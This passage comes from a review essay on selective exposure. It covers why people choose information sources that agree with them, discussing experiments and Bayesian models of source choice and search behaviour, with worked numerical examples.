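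A senator who judges public opinion by likes would therefore conclude that voters want contempt. Ordinary people make a similar mistake. Heltzel found that most people like allies who engage constructively with opponents, but think their own view is unusual and expect others to punish such engagement. If so, some people may avoid opposing sources because they fear a penalty that most of their friends wouldn't impose. Heltzel tried to correct the mistake by showing people that the two parties were less polarized than they thought, but this didn't change their beliefs about their allies or make them more willing to engage with opposing views. Telling them directly that their allies approve of such engagement might work better.

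Hussein and Wheeler's results suggest that the fear is sometimes justified. Someone may be right to expect approval for saying she tries to understand the other side, but trouble if her friends find out exactly whom she has been reading.

### Choosing with other people watching

If reading the other side can help or harm a reputation, people should choose differently when others can see their choices. The older experiments offer only a weak test of this. Groups whose answers were anonymous had a stronger preference for agreement (0.45) than groups whose answers weren't (0.32). Hart and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people try to look unbiased, but the difference disappears after adjusting for the motives behind people's choices. They also point out that anonymity alone is hard to interpret, because its effect should depend on the audience. For example, a student may want to seem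 fair-minded to a psychologist but loyal to her friends.

Experiments that specify the audience produce bigger differences. In 1998, Lundgren and Prislin gave some participants a reason to make a good impression and others a reason to defend their view. Those trying to make a good impression preferred opposing sources (−0.51), and those defending their view preferred agreeing ones (0.42). But participants with neither motive also leaned towards opposing sources (−0.26), so wanting to make a good impression may have added little.

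In a 2005 experiment by Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, people made a decision on someone else's behalf, and some expected to meet that person. Those who expected no meeting strongly preferred information against their choice (−0.81), while those who expected one strongly preferred information in its favour (1.14). Among people who only made a recommendation, expecting a meeting made hardly any difference (0.78 without, 0.84 with). Someone who must face the person affected by their decision will need reasons for it, so an audience can make supporting information more useful as well as making criticism more embarrassing.

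Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, compared visible actions, liking and sharing posts, with a less visible one, opening them to read. They built a mock social media site and gave people in Britain and the United States two minutes with a feed of left-wing and right-wing posts. The site cut each post short, and users could click to read the rest, like the post or share it. For users one standard deviation further to the right politically, the odds of opening a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one were only about 8 percent higher, but the odds of liking or sharing one were nearly twice as high. In the American sample chosen to resemble the population, the odds of liking or sharing one were more than three times as high.

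Barrie and colleagues didn't vary who was watching, so we can't conclude from their study that people read widely in private and show loyalty in public. Their participants knew they were on a research site, where no friend would see what they liked. A like usually expresses approval, so people would give more likes to their own side even if they were alone. The political slant of a shortened post may also have been less obvious than on a real site, which would make reading look more balanced than it normally is.

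The study does show how much the choice of measure matters. Likes and comments don't measure what people choose to read, and they can give different impressions of people's interest in the other side. The participants seem to have little interest in it if judged by their likes, while Mochon and Schwartz's Facebook users seem more interested in the other side than in their own if judged by their comments.

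Buder and colleagues varied the audience more directly by changing how many comments in a forum agreed with the participant. Students in a hostile forum were as willing to reply as students in a balanced one, but they seemed less inclined to reply to opponents. This difference just missed statistical significance in the main analysis, which included only 20 students in the hostile forum, but it was significant when the researchers excluded fewer participants. People who are outnumbered may still join a discussion but challenge their opponents less.

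Replying in a hostile forum differs from choosing what to read in front of one's allies. Researchers could study the latter by letting people choose between agreeing and opposing articles and telling some of them that members of their own party would see their choices. Based on Heltzel's findings, these people would choose fewer opposing articles than people who choose in private, even if the party members who saw the choices thought better of those who had chosen more opposing articles.

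## Trust and information value: when a strong prior favours the agreeing source

People may choose sources that agree with them because they expect those sources to be right more often, even when they have no debate to prepare for, no friends watching and no fear of contradiction. This is the main alternative to the explanation that people avoid opposing sources because disagreement is uncomfortable. It assumes only that readers have a prior belief, not that they want to protect it, and economists have worked out when such a prior favours the agreeing source.

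### How a prior affects trust

Suppose the coffee roaster is 80 percent sure that coffee is harmless and picks up a health magazine she has never read. She thinks half of all such magazines are careful and get 90 percent of questions right, while the other half are careless and get only 50 percent right. This one reports that coffee is harmful. A careful magazine would report that either by mistake (0.8 × 0.1) or because it is true (0.2 × 0.9), which adds up to 26 percent of the time. A careless one would report it 50 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this magazine is careful falls from 50 percent to

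$$\frac{0.26}{0.26 + 0.50} \approx 0.34$$

If the magazine had reported that coffee is harmless, the chance would have risen to 60 percent. A customer who is 80 percent sure that coffee is harmful would draw the opposite conclusions from the same two articles, and neither customer would be reasoning badly.

The roaster's trust carries over to subjects she has no opinion about. On the next question, she should expect a magazine that called coffee harmful to be right 64 percent of the time and one that called it harmless to be right 74 percent of the time. So she has a reason to prefer advice about sleep from the magazine that called coffee harmless. If a magazine contradicts her on three separate questions, each of which she was 80 percent sure about, the chance that it is careful drops to 12 percent. If it agrees with her on all three, the chance is 76 percent.

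Those last figures depend on her three opinions being independent. If she got all three from the same trade magazine, she is only checking whether other magazines agree with that one, and a single bad source could make her distrust several good ones.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, applied this kind of inference to the news business. If readers judge accuracy partly by agreement, a publisher who wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to slant the news towards what readers already believe. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, this can happen even if readers don't want confirmation, reporters aren't promoting their own views and politicians don't interfere. It can also leave everyone, including readers, worse off.

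Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when readers get independent evidence of the truth. For example, people can check a weather forecast the next day but may wait decades to learn whether coffee harms the heart. Competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce slant.

### Testing trust against discomfort

In *Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility*, Metzger, Hartsell and Flanagin (2015) showed each of 2,146 American adults a screenshot of one news site, which was either well known (Fox News, NPR or CNN) or a conservative, liberal or moderate blog. The screenshot contained one story, about same-sex marriage or funding for Planned Parenthood, that leaned left, leaned right or gave both sides. Participants rated their discomfort, the site's credibility and how likely they would be to choose the site in future. The table gives the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, for people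 who identified with a party on the left or right.

| Rating | Opposing source | Balanced source | Agreeing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 2.92 | 2.58 | 2.36 |
| Credibility | 2.31 | 3.14 | 3.05 |
| Likelihood of choosing it in future | 1.70 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Metzger and colleagues conclude that trust explains people's choices better than discomfort does. Balanced sources made people more uncomfortable than agreeing ones, but people trusted the two about equally and were about equally willing to use them again. Average discomfort was below the midpoint of the scale for every kind of source.

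I don't think the averages favour trust this clearly.

The order of the averages matches discomfort at least as well. People were most willing to return to the sources that made them least uncomfortable, and the sources they found most credible came second. The difference between 2.52 and 2.34 is not quite statistically significant, so the study can't settle the matter. We would also expect low discomfort if people avoid opposing views because they overestimate how bad they will feel, as Dorison and colleagues found.

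The study may also overstate how much partisans trust balanced sources. Metzger and colleagues excluded anyone who misjudged a site's politics, so the ratings of balanced sites come only from people who placed them exactly in the middle. This left out Republicans who thought CNN was liberal, the sort of readers who would distrust it.

Distrust and discomfort may also cause each other. Someone may call an article unreliable because it upset her, in which case her low rating is not a separate explanation from discomfort. The researchers also assigned the sites, so participants only said what they would choose in future.

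In the clearest result, partisans gave opposing sites with opposing stories a credibility rating of only 2.18. The rating rose to 2.89 when either the site or the story was balanced, close to the 2.97 for agreeing sites with agreeing stories. Independents, who had no party to defend, also trusted slanted sites less than balanced ones (2.38 against 2.98), so distrust of a slanted source need not come from a threat to one's own side.

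A better way to test the role of trust is to change what people know about a source. *Biases in Information Selection and Processing* (Faia, Fuster and colleagues, 2021) did this in one of two surveys of Americans in May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

In the first survey, 2,440 people chose between an optimistic and a pessimistic headline without knowing who published either article. People who were already more pessimistic about the pandemic tended to choose the pessimistic headline, whether the subject was health or the economy. People at greater risk from the virus didn't favour reassuring news, so a wish for comfort doesn't explain the choices.

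Half of the participants then received the article they had chosen and half received the other one. People who got their chosen article rated it about 0.4 standard deviations more reliable. They also spent $4.50 more of a $50 budget on advertising its publisher, whose name they still didn't know. The article's tone had more effect on their forecasts too. Getting the chosen article increased the effect of a pessimistic article on the stated chances of high unemployment and many deaths by over 4 percentage points among people who chose to read about health, and by about 8 to 11 points among those who chose the economy.

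The roaster's calculation about the health magazine predicts the same pattern in the reliability ratings and the advertising, which Faia and colleagues consider hard to explain without bias. A pessimist who reads good news from an unknown publisher should think the publisher a little less likely to be careful, and so be less keen to promote it. The survey doesn't show whether people discounted the articles by more than their priors justified.

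In the second survey, 1,571 people chose between a pessimistic Fox News article about how long the pandemic would last and an optimistic *New York Times* article about vaccines. Faia and colleagues chose this pairing because people expected liberal outlets to be gloomier about the pandemic. One group never learned the sources, another learned them after choosing, and a third knew them from the start.

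In the third group, people's beliefs about the pandemic no longer predicted which article they chose, and they picked the outlet that matched their politics instead. Liberals were generally more pessimistic about the pandemic, so the unusual pairing made many of them choose between an outlet they liked and a message they expected. In everyday life, the outlets people like usually carry the messages they expect, so it is hard to tell which of the two a reader is choosing.

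Learning the source after choosing an article had less effect. People rated an article more favourably if it came from an outlet on their side, but only if they had thought that outlet very unlikely to publish it. Liberals who learned that their pessimistic article came from Fox News changed their forecasts as much as liberals who didn't know the source. An outlet's name may therefore put people off reading evidence that they would have accepted.

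### Choosing a source with known error rates

Even someone who knows exactly how often each source is wrong can have a good reason to prefer the agreeing one. Suppose the roaster can consult only one source about whether coffee is harmless, and all she wants is to be right. The source can fail her in two ways. It can talk her out of her view when she is right, with probability F, or leave her view standing when she is wrong, with probability M. If her prior is p and she follows the source, her chance of ending up right is

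$$1 - pF - (1-p)M$$

The surer she is, the more F matters and the less M does.

Bias by commission means that a source sometimes reports falsely in favour of its side. Suppose a coffee trade magazine always reports that coffee is harmless if it is, but also reports this with probability a if coffee is harmful. It never raises a false alarm, so F is 0 and M is a. A hostile doctor's newsletter always reports harm if there is any, but also reports it with probability b if there is none, so F is b and M is 0. The roaster will be wrong with probability (1 − p)a if she follows the magazine and pb if she follows the newsletter. She should therefore consult the newsletter, the opposing source, only if

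$$b < \frac{1-p}{p}\,a$$

At a prior of 0.8, the opposing source is worth consulting only if its error rate is less than a quarter of the agreeing source's. If the error rates are equal, anyone with a prior above 0.5 should consult the agreeing source. The table shows how often a person would be right if the agreeing source had an error rate of 0.7 and the opposing source had one of 0.3.

| Prior | No source | Agreeing source | Opposing source |
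|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 72% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 86% | 80% |

At a prior of 0.6, the newsletter, which is the more reliable opposing source, is clearly better. At 0.8, it is useless because a report of harm lowers the chance that coffee is harmless only from 80 percent to 55 percent, so harmless is still the better guess. The roaster would be right 76 percent of the time if she followed the newsletter and 80 percent if she ignored it. The magazine misses harm more often than the newsletter raises a false alarm, but it reports harm only when coffee is harmful, so she could be certain of such a report. With these error rates, the agreeing source becomes the better choice once the prior exceeds 0.7.

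The advice reverses when sources are biased by omission. Such a source never reports anything false but sometimes omits facts that hurt its side. Suppose each source reveals the truth with probability 0.8 when the truth favours its side and 0.6 when the truth favours the other. Neither source can lead the roaster to abandon a correct view, so F is 0 for both and only M matters. With a prior of 0.8, she will be wrong only if coffee is harmful and her source doesn't report it. That happens 8 percent of the time with the magazine (0.2 × 0.4) and 4 percent with the newsletter (0.2 × 0.2), so she is right 92 percent of the time with the agreeing source and 96 percent with the opposing one.

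She can also learn from what a source leaves out. If the newsletter reports nothing bad about coffee, her confidence should rise from 80 to 89 percent, because the doctor would have been keen to report any harm. If the magazine reports nothing good, her confidence should fall from 80 to 67 percent.

Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources*, show that whenever the two sources are mirror images of each other, the agreeing source is better if the bias is by commission and the opposing source is better if it is by omission.

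Real outlets raise some false alarms and miss some real harms. Suppose the newsletter raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when coffee is harmless and misses 20 percent of real harms, while the magazine raises no false alarms but misses 60 percent of real harms. For a reader who is 80 percent sure that coffee is harmless, each source can be expected to be right 88 percent of the time. A less certain reader does better with the newsletter, and a more certain one does better with the magazine.

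A reader's choice therefore depends on how she thinks the other side slants its news. She has reason to avoid its journalists if she thinks they make things up. If she thinks they are honest but selective, they are the most likely to tell her what her own side left out. Two equally confident readers could disagree about this and reasonably choose different sources.

### What people do when only accuracy counts

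In 2017, researchers tested the rule for bias by commission online with 201 Americans. Participants won a dollar for correctly guessing the colour of a ball from an urn of ten, in which either six or eight were blue. Before guessing, they had to consult either a blue expert or a red one. Some experts knew the colour and reported it truthfully, and the rest knew nothing and always named their own colour. Participants knew how common each kind of expert was, so they didn't have to guess how far to trust them, and they were unlikely to have an emotional attachment to blue.

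When half of the experts on each side knew nothing, participants correctly chose to consult the agreeing (blue) expert in 66 percent of decisions with six blue balls and 70 percent with eight. These rates are close to the 66 percent that the average effect in Hart and colleagues' meta-analysis implies for a choice between two articles. The tasks are too different to conclude much from the exact match, but people can evidently show a preference for agreement of this size even when no discomfort, values or commitment are involved.

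The researchers then made the opposing expert more reliable, with error rates of 0.3 for red and 0.7 for blue. Participants consulted the red expert in about 76 percent of decisions, whether there were six blue balls or eight. This was the right choice with six blue balls, but with eight they would have done better with the blue expert. In the eight-ball case, they guessed less accurately than if they had ignored the experts and always guessed blue.

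Participants seem to have chosen the more reliable expert and neglected how likely blue was to begin with. Or they may have wanted a conclusive answer. With eight blue balls, the red expert gave a conclusive answer 56 percent of the time, by saying that the ball was blue, while the blue expert gave one only 6 percent of the time. But participants often failed to act on conclusive answers, which makes this explanation less likely.

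Most people will consult an opposing source if they know it is more reliable, even when consulting it isn't worthwhile. Outside the laboratory, they have no figures for reliability, and their priors make them think opposing sources are less reliable.

Charness and colleagues tested both kinds of bias on the same 344 participants at a Californian university. Participants chose one of two computerised advisers, then guessed the colour of a ball for $10, with priors between 0.7 and 0.8. In the commission problems, each adviser had an error rate of 0.3. In the omission problems, each adviser revealed the ball's colour with probability 0.7 if it was the colour the adviser was biased towards, and 0.3 otherwise. At a prior of 0.8, participants would be right 94 percent of the time with the better adviser in either type of problem, but with the worse one they would be right only 80 percent of the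 time under commission and 86 percent under omission.

Participants chose the better adviser 64 percent of the time with commission but only 52 percent with omission. They did understand the task, since they chose the better adviser 89 percent of the time when both leaned the same way and one was plainly better.

About 70 percent of participants followed one of four rules in their twelve main choices, with no more than two exceptions. If everyone had chosen at random, fewer than 8 percent would have appeared to follow one. The table shows the share of these participants who followed each rule and how much of the possible improvement in accuracy they achieved.

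| Rule | Choice with commission | Choice with omission | Share of participants | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Agreeing | Opposing | 35% | 91% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Agreeing | Agreeing | 35% | 43–48% |
| Contradiction-seeking | Opposing | Opposing | 17% | 43–48% |
| Certainty-seeking | Opposing | Agreeing | 13% | 19% |

Confirmation-seekers were as common as people who chose optimally, and contradiction-seekers were half as common. In this experiment, people who always consulted the other side learned no more than people who never did, though they may look more open-minded, because each strategy was right for only one of the two kinds of bias.

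Confirmation-seekers can't have been protecting beliefs they cared about, since the likelier colour kept changing, and they can't have distrusted the other adviser, since they knew its exact error rates. When Charness and colleagues asked participants to write advice for future participants, many confirmation-seekers recommended the adviser that was most accurate about the likelier colour. This is a mistake when the bias is by omission, because someone who would have guessed green anyway gains nothing from hearing that the ball is green and needs a source that will show when it isn't.

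Participants who reasoned better chose optimally more often. Among the quarter with the highest scores on a set of reasoning tests, 52 percent chose optimally and 14 percent sought confirmation, compared with 13 and 30 percent in the lowest quarter.

People were much better at using a good source than at choosing one. Charness and colleagues, who later assigned advisers to some participants, estimate that if confirmation-seekers had always had the better adviser, they would have achieved 77 percent of the possible improvement instead of 41 percent. So some people who never choose an opposing source might still learn a lot from one if they came across it.

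The published version of *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2021) also attributes the preference for agreeing sources to errors in reasoning about which source is more informative. If that's right, fact-checking and other efforts to build trust won't fully remove the preference, because it can persist even when people know exactly how far to trust each source. It's hard to say how much of everyday selective exposure comes from this mistake.

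### Searching for longer

So far, the reader has consulted one source and then decided. Che and Mierendorff (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, study a reader who can keep searching, though searching takes time or effort. Their sources have a bias by commission, meaning that each supports its own side unless it has proof that the other side is right. A source doesn't always find or publish that proof.

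Che and Mierendorff illustrate this with an example that allows up to two rounds of search. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and each round subtracts 0.125. When a source's own side is wrong, the source publishes proof of that 85 percent of the time. Someone who is more than 93 percent sure should decide without consulting either source. Someone between 73 and 93 percent sure should consult the agreeing source once and then decide. Someone less than 73 percent sure should start with the opposing source.

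The reason is a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose the roaster is 70 percent sure that coffee is harmless. If she reads the trade magazine, she will decide after one round and be right 95.5 percent of the time. If she starts with the doctor's newsletter, there is a 59.5 percent chance that it will report that coffee is harmless, and she can stop. Otherwise her confidence falls to 26 percent, and she needs a second round. Starting with the newsletter takes 1.4 rounds on average and makes her right 98.4 percent of the time. After a deduction for searching, this strategy is worth 0.793, and reading the magazine is worth 0.785.

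The difference is tiny, and it reverses if she is 80 percent sure, because starting with the newsletter then improves her accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, which isn't worth the extra time. Real readers could hardly notice these differences, so the general pattern matters more than the exact thresholds.

The less confident roaster reads the newsletter because she hopes to find proof that she is right. Good news about coffee is most convincing when it comes from someone who would rather not report it. Che and Mierendorff cite a 2011 study by Chiang and Knight, who found that a newspaper's endorsement of a presidential candidate influenced readers only if it went against the paper's usual politics. Someone who reads the other side's newspaper may therefore be looking for confirmation of their own view.

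In the full model, people can search for as long as they like. Those who are fairly sure read agreeing sources, grow more confident as long as no proof against their view appears, and eventually stop, sometimes with the wrong answer. Those who are unsure read opposing sources and grow less confident until they divide their time equally between the two sides. They stop only when they find proof, so they never decide wrongly, but the search can take a long time. Che and Mierendorff call the first pattern an echo chamber and the second an anti-echo chamber.

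In the model, people start with opposing sources only when searching takes little time or effort. If it takes more, everyone who searches reads agreeing sources, and if it takes too much, nobody searches. The model therefore predicts that people who are short of time will be more selective, even if they have no wish to defend their views.

This model fits Jang's finding that fully confident readers were more selective than those who felt uninformed. It doesn't fit the experiments on defensive confidence, though it includes nothing that corresponds to skill in argument. The model also predicts that people who have made up their minds will stop reading, but in Lazarsfeld's Ohio study they followed the campaign more closely than the undecided did. They must have had some reason to read other than deciding how to vote.

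### Whether confirmation bias is adaptive

Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) go further in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, arguing that preferring sources that agree with us minimises errors and could have given our ancestors an evolutionary advantage. Their model uses quantum probability, a mathematical framework from physics in which the order of two observations can affect the result. They suggest that people's judgements may follow similar rules, not that the brain is physically a quantum computer.

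In the model, someone compares two hypotheses and can choose from a continuous range of sources, from those that lean towards the first to those that lean towards the second. If she thinks both equally likely, she makes the fewest mistakes with a neutral source. As she becomes surer of one, the best source leans further towards it. If she chooses the best source every time, she needs to remember only the latest result, and her chance of error falls exponentially as she collects more evidence. In one example where she starts undecided, it falls from 31 percent after one observation to about 5 percent after ten.

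In this model, the best source for someone who is nearly certain of a hypothesis always supports it if it is true and often supports it if it is false. This is an agreeing source with a bias by commission, and choosing it follows from ordinary probability. The model includes no sources with a bias by omission, for which the advice would be the opposite.

The advantage over unselective reading is also smaller than the word "exponentially" suggests. By a standard result in statistics, repeated independent observations from a single source reduce errors exponentially too. Brody and colleagues compare their ideal reader with one who has to use the same source every time. They report that the second reader's chance of error falls very slowly, but in their own comparison it falls at about half the ideal reader's exponential rate. Some of the ideal reader's advantage comes from having a choice of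 source at all.

Another of their examples shows that the conclusion depends on what the reader wants. A reader who is 70 percent sure of her view can choose between only two newspapers, one that leans towards it and one that leans against it. The agreeing newspaper reduces her chance of error from 30 to 27 percent. The opposing one doesn't reduce it, because nothing it prints would change her decision. But by the usual mathematical measure, the opposing newspaper gives her nearly twice as much information, so she might reasonably prefer it if she has more decisions to make later.

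The paper contains no data on people's choices, and it assumes that every source is honest apart from random noise. Brody and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be reasonable in physics but often isn't in social matters, where someone could exploit the bias to mislead people. They have shown that a preference for agreement can be the best policy in a particular environment, but not that human confirmation bias evolved for that reason or that it works well for someone choosing a newspaper.

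### What the models leave out

All the models of choice between sources with known error rates take the prior as given, regardless of where it came from. If the roaster is 80 percent sure because she has read twenty independent studies, she can reasonably use that figure to choose her next source. But if her confidence comes from reading the same claim twenty times in the trade magazine, her prior already includes the magazine's bias, and she will keep returning to the magazine if she follows the formula.

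The models also assume that people gain something by being right. The roaster does if she can still get out of her lease, but a voter gains almost nothing from a more accurate opinion about foreign policy. For the voter, even a little discomfort, amusement or disapproval from friends could easily outweigh a source's information value.

Information value also can't explain why the surest people would be the most selective. Suppose both sources have a bias by commission and an error rate of 0.5. At a prior of 0.8, the agreeing source makes a reader right 10 percentage points more often than the opposing one. At 0.95, the advantage is only 2.5 points, because she would nearly always be right without reading anything. If people that sure of their views still strongly prefer agreeing sources, they probably have some other reason.

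The most important omission from these models is commitment. A prior measures only confidence, so the models treat two people who are both 80 percent sure the same way, even if one of them has staked her savings on being right. The closest thing to commitment in Che and Mierendorff's model is the loss from a wrong decision, and when that loss is larger, more people should start with opposing sources. Experiments on commitment have generally found the reverse. The models include the roaster's loss from acting on a mistaken belief, but after she has signed the lease, she may fear learning that she was wrong more than she fears that loss.

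## Search questions: how one-sided queries produce one-sided evidence

People often have to ask a question before they can choose between sources. If the coffee roaster types "coffee health benefits" into a search engine, she will get mostly good news about coffee, even if she sincerely wants to know whether it is healthy. The hostile doctor's articles don't come up because she didn't ask about risks, not because she avoided them.

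### Testing a guess with examples that fit it

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes a puzzle in which 29 young adults had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. They knew that 2, 4, 6 fitted the rule, and they could propose other sets and hear whether those fitted too. People who try the puzzle tend to guess something like "numbers that go up by two" and propose 6, 8, 10 or 1, 3, 5. Every set fits, so they grow confident and announce their guess, but the actual rule is only that the numbers go up. Only six of the 29 found it without announcing a wrong rule first.

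Wason took this as a sign that people seek confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, instead call it a positive test strategy: checking cases where the hypothesis predicts a yes. Such a test can still disprove the hypothesis, because the answer can be no. If the rule had been "three even numbers", testing 1, 3, 5 would have shown that "up by two" was wrong.

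Positive tests don't expose the wrong guess in Wason's puzzle because the guess is narrower than the rule. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who thinks only television advertising will work for a product, when any visual medium would. Every television campaign succeeds, so the manufacturer never learns that magazine advertisements would work too. To discover the mistake, the manufacturer would have to try a medium that seemed likely to fail.

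Positive tests work much better when people are investigating something rare. Suppose a doctor thinks that coffee gives palpitations to people with a certain gene and to nobody else. Of 1,000 coffee drinkers, 100 have the gene and 100 have palpitations, but only 60 have both. The doctor is therefore wrong about 40 people with the gene and 40 people without it. Someone with the gene has a 40 percent chance of being a counterexample (40 in 100), while someone without it has only a 4.4 percent chance (40 in 900). In general, if the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, a positive test is

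$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

times as likely to expose a mistake as a negative one, where p is the share of all cases that have the property. Here p is 0.1, so the positive test is nine times as likely to do so. The advantage disappears when p reaches 0.5. Klayman and Ha think that most of what people investigate is rare, so looking for examples that fit is usually a sensible habit.

Testing a hypothesis by looking for evidence that fits it can be sensible, but not when the answer would be the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. In experiments that Klayman and Ha review, people testing whether someone was an extrovert often chose questions such as how she would liven up a party. An introvert could answer that just as well, so the answer reveals little. People chose better questions when more informative ones were available, though they still preferred those to which a yes would support their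 hypothesis.

A search for "coffee health benefits" is similar to the question about the party. Suppose it brings up a page of favourable articles 95 percent of the time if coffee is healthy overall and 90 percent of the time if it isn't. If the roaster is 80 percent sure that coffee is healthy, seeing such a page should make her only 81 percent sure. But if she treats the page as ten independent studies in coffee's favour, she will become much surer.

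### Searching piece by piece

People who have already made a decision may search differently depending on whether they see the available items all at once or one at a time. *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions* (Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2001) points out that experiments usually show participants all the titles at once. Outside the laboratory, people tend to find one item, read it and then look for another.

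To compare the two, Jonas and colleagues asked 36 people in Munich for a preliminary decision on whether health insurance should cover alternative medicine. The participants could then choose from 16 expert articles, half supporting their decision and half opposing it. Some saw summaries of all 16 together, while others saw one supporting and one opposing summary at a time and read any articles they had chosen before seeing the next pair. The table shows the average number of articles they chose.

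| Summaries | Agreeing articles | Opposing articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 3.17 | 2.39 | 0.78 |
| Two at a time | 5.28 | 2.94 | 2.33 |

People who searched piece by piece chose at least as many opposing articles as the others did, and many more agreeing ones. The difference between the number of agreeing and opposing articles tripled, but the share of agreeing articles rose only from 57 to 64 percent.

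A second experiment, with 60 students, separated the effect of seeing titles one at a time from the effect of reading articles along the way. Only seeing titles one at a time made a difference. People who saw them that way chose, on average, 2.77 more agreeing than opposing articles, compared with 1.03 for people who saw the full list.

One possible reason is that people who see one title at a time lose track of how one-sided their choices have become. To test this, Jonas and colleagues showed 17 students a record of their first eight decisions before giving them a list of eight more titles. The students didn't correct the imbalance, which was 0.94 articles in the first round and 1.12 in the second.

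Jonas and colleagues think instead that when people see a title on its own, they compare it with their decision, which keeps the decision in mind and strengthens their commitment to it. When people see a full list, they compare the articles with each other. In a fourth experiment, some participants had to rate each article's likely credibility and persuasiveness, and its author's competence, before deciding whether to read it. Among those who saw one title at a time, this reduced the difference from 3.07 articles to 1.07, the same as for people who saw the full list and gave no ratings. If this explanation is right, asking "Is this likely to be any good?" before opening an article could make a reader less selective.

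These experiments were small, with about 15 to 18 people per condition, and all used the same topic. Nearly everyone favoured covering alternative medicine, and the few who didn't showed no clear preference for agreeing articles. Jonas and colleagues found the effect of piecemeal presentation again in a follow-up, *Konfirmatorische Informationssuche bei simultaner vs. sequentieller Informationsvorgabe*. But Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011), in *The process of selective exposure*, found that the preference weakens as a search goes on, so a long search may be less one-sided overall than at the start. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports that prior preferences had no effect on which information people selected, though they did bias how people evaluated it.

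### Looking longer at the option already chosen

People can also search unevenly when they have no reason to care about the answer. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2022), participants briefly saw two patches of dots and chose the one they thought had more. They said how confident they were, then had four seconds to look freely at either patch before choosing again. The 28 people in the analysis spent more time looking at the patch they had chosen, especially when they were confident. Those who looked at it longer were less likely to change their minds.

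Looking again at the patch people chose is more like a positive test than like reading an article that agrees with them, because the second look may reveal fewer dots than they expected. The patch also stayed highlighted after they chose it, which may have drawn their eyes to it.

A second experiment, with 18 people in the analysis, compared free viewing with viewing times set by the experimenters. When people controlled their own viewing, they were again more likely to keep their choice the longer they looked at the chosen patch. When the experimenters set the times, extra time on the chosen patch made no difference. Kaanders and colleagues conclude that evidence affects later choices more when people have actively sought it.

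A simpler explanation is that someone who begins to doubt her first answer may look more at the other patch and then switch, so where she looks could reflect her opinion rather than cause it. Kaanders and colleagues argue against this, saying that looking predicted later confidence only in the first experiment, but their reported results show the link in both.

The finding about confidence matches Knobloch‐Westerwick and Meng's finding that more certain readers of political articles read more on their own side. Confidence in the dots task is certainty about an answer, not defensive confidence, because nobody has to defend an opinion about dots in a debate. Free and fixed viewing led to about equally accurate answers, so uneven looking did no obvious harm in this task.

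### The words people type into a search engine

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants to test whether people's beliefs affect their search terms, and whether those terms in turn affect their beliefs. In one study, 768 people gave their opinions on six topics and wrote down what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each search term leaned.

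In six further studies, with 1,658 participants in total, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The last column of the table shows how far apart the two groups' beliefs were afterwards, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Search terms that leaned one way | Correlation between belief and search term | Difference in beliefs after opposite searches |
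|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Economic effects of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Social effects of bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

One-sided searches can strongly affect beliefs, but most people don't write one-sided search terms, and their beliefs only weakly predict what they type. The last column overstates the usual effect of searching because everyone in those studies had to use a slanted phrase.

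The correlation between belief and wording was stronger (0.34) when 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, and the correlation was still 0.31 without them. People may not recognise or admit such a motive, but these answers suggest that most one-sided wording is unintentional.

In another study, Leung and Urminsky showed three groups the same balanced results but told each group they came from a different search term. The groups' beliefs didn't differ, so the effect of the Google searches came from what people read, not from the search term itself. The effect can also carry over to behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52 percent of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36 percent of those who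 had searched for its risks.

A study of 751 people tested how beliefs affect searches and how those searches affect beliefs afterwards. Everyone rated caffeine's health effects and wrote a search term, but only half searched with their own term, while the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own term, each extra point in their rating before searching was associated with 0.64 extra points afterwards. The broad search reduced this to 0.55, so people who started with different beliefs ended up somewhat closer together than those who used their own terms.

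That is a modest improvement. The direction of people's search terms accounted for only about 7 percent of the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Most people who kept their beliefs after searching must have done so for other reasons, which could include having been right to begin with.

Searching again didn't help in a study of 130 people, whose later beliefs matched their earlier ones at least as closely after two searches as after one. To help, a second search may need to test a second hypothesis. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 version of Wason's puzzle in which the experimenters labelled sets DAX if they fitted the rule and MED if they didn't. Participants treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover, ran positive tests of both, and solved the puzzle much more often. In the same way, the roaster could search for coffee's benefits and then for its risks, so that two one-sided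 searches together gave her both cases.

Asking people to consider the opposite search can reduce the effect of a one-sided query. In another of Leung and Urminsky's studies, people who searched for caffeine's benefits ended up 1.67 points more positive on a seven-point scale than people who searched for its risks. The gap was 0.87 points when participants first considered how the opposite search might have changed their views.

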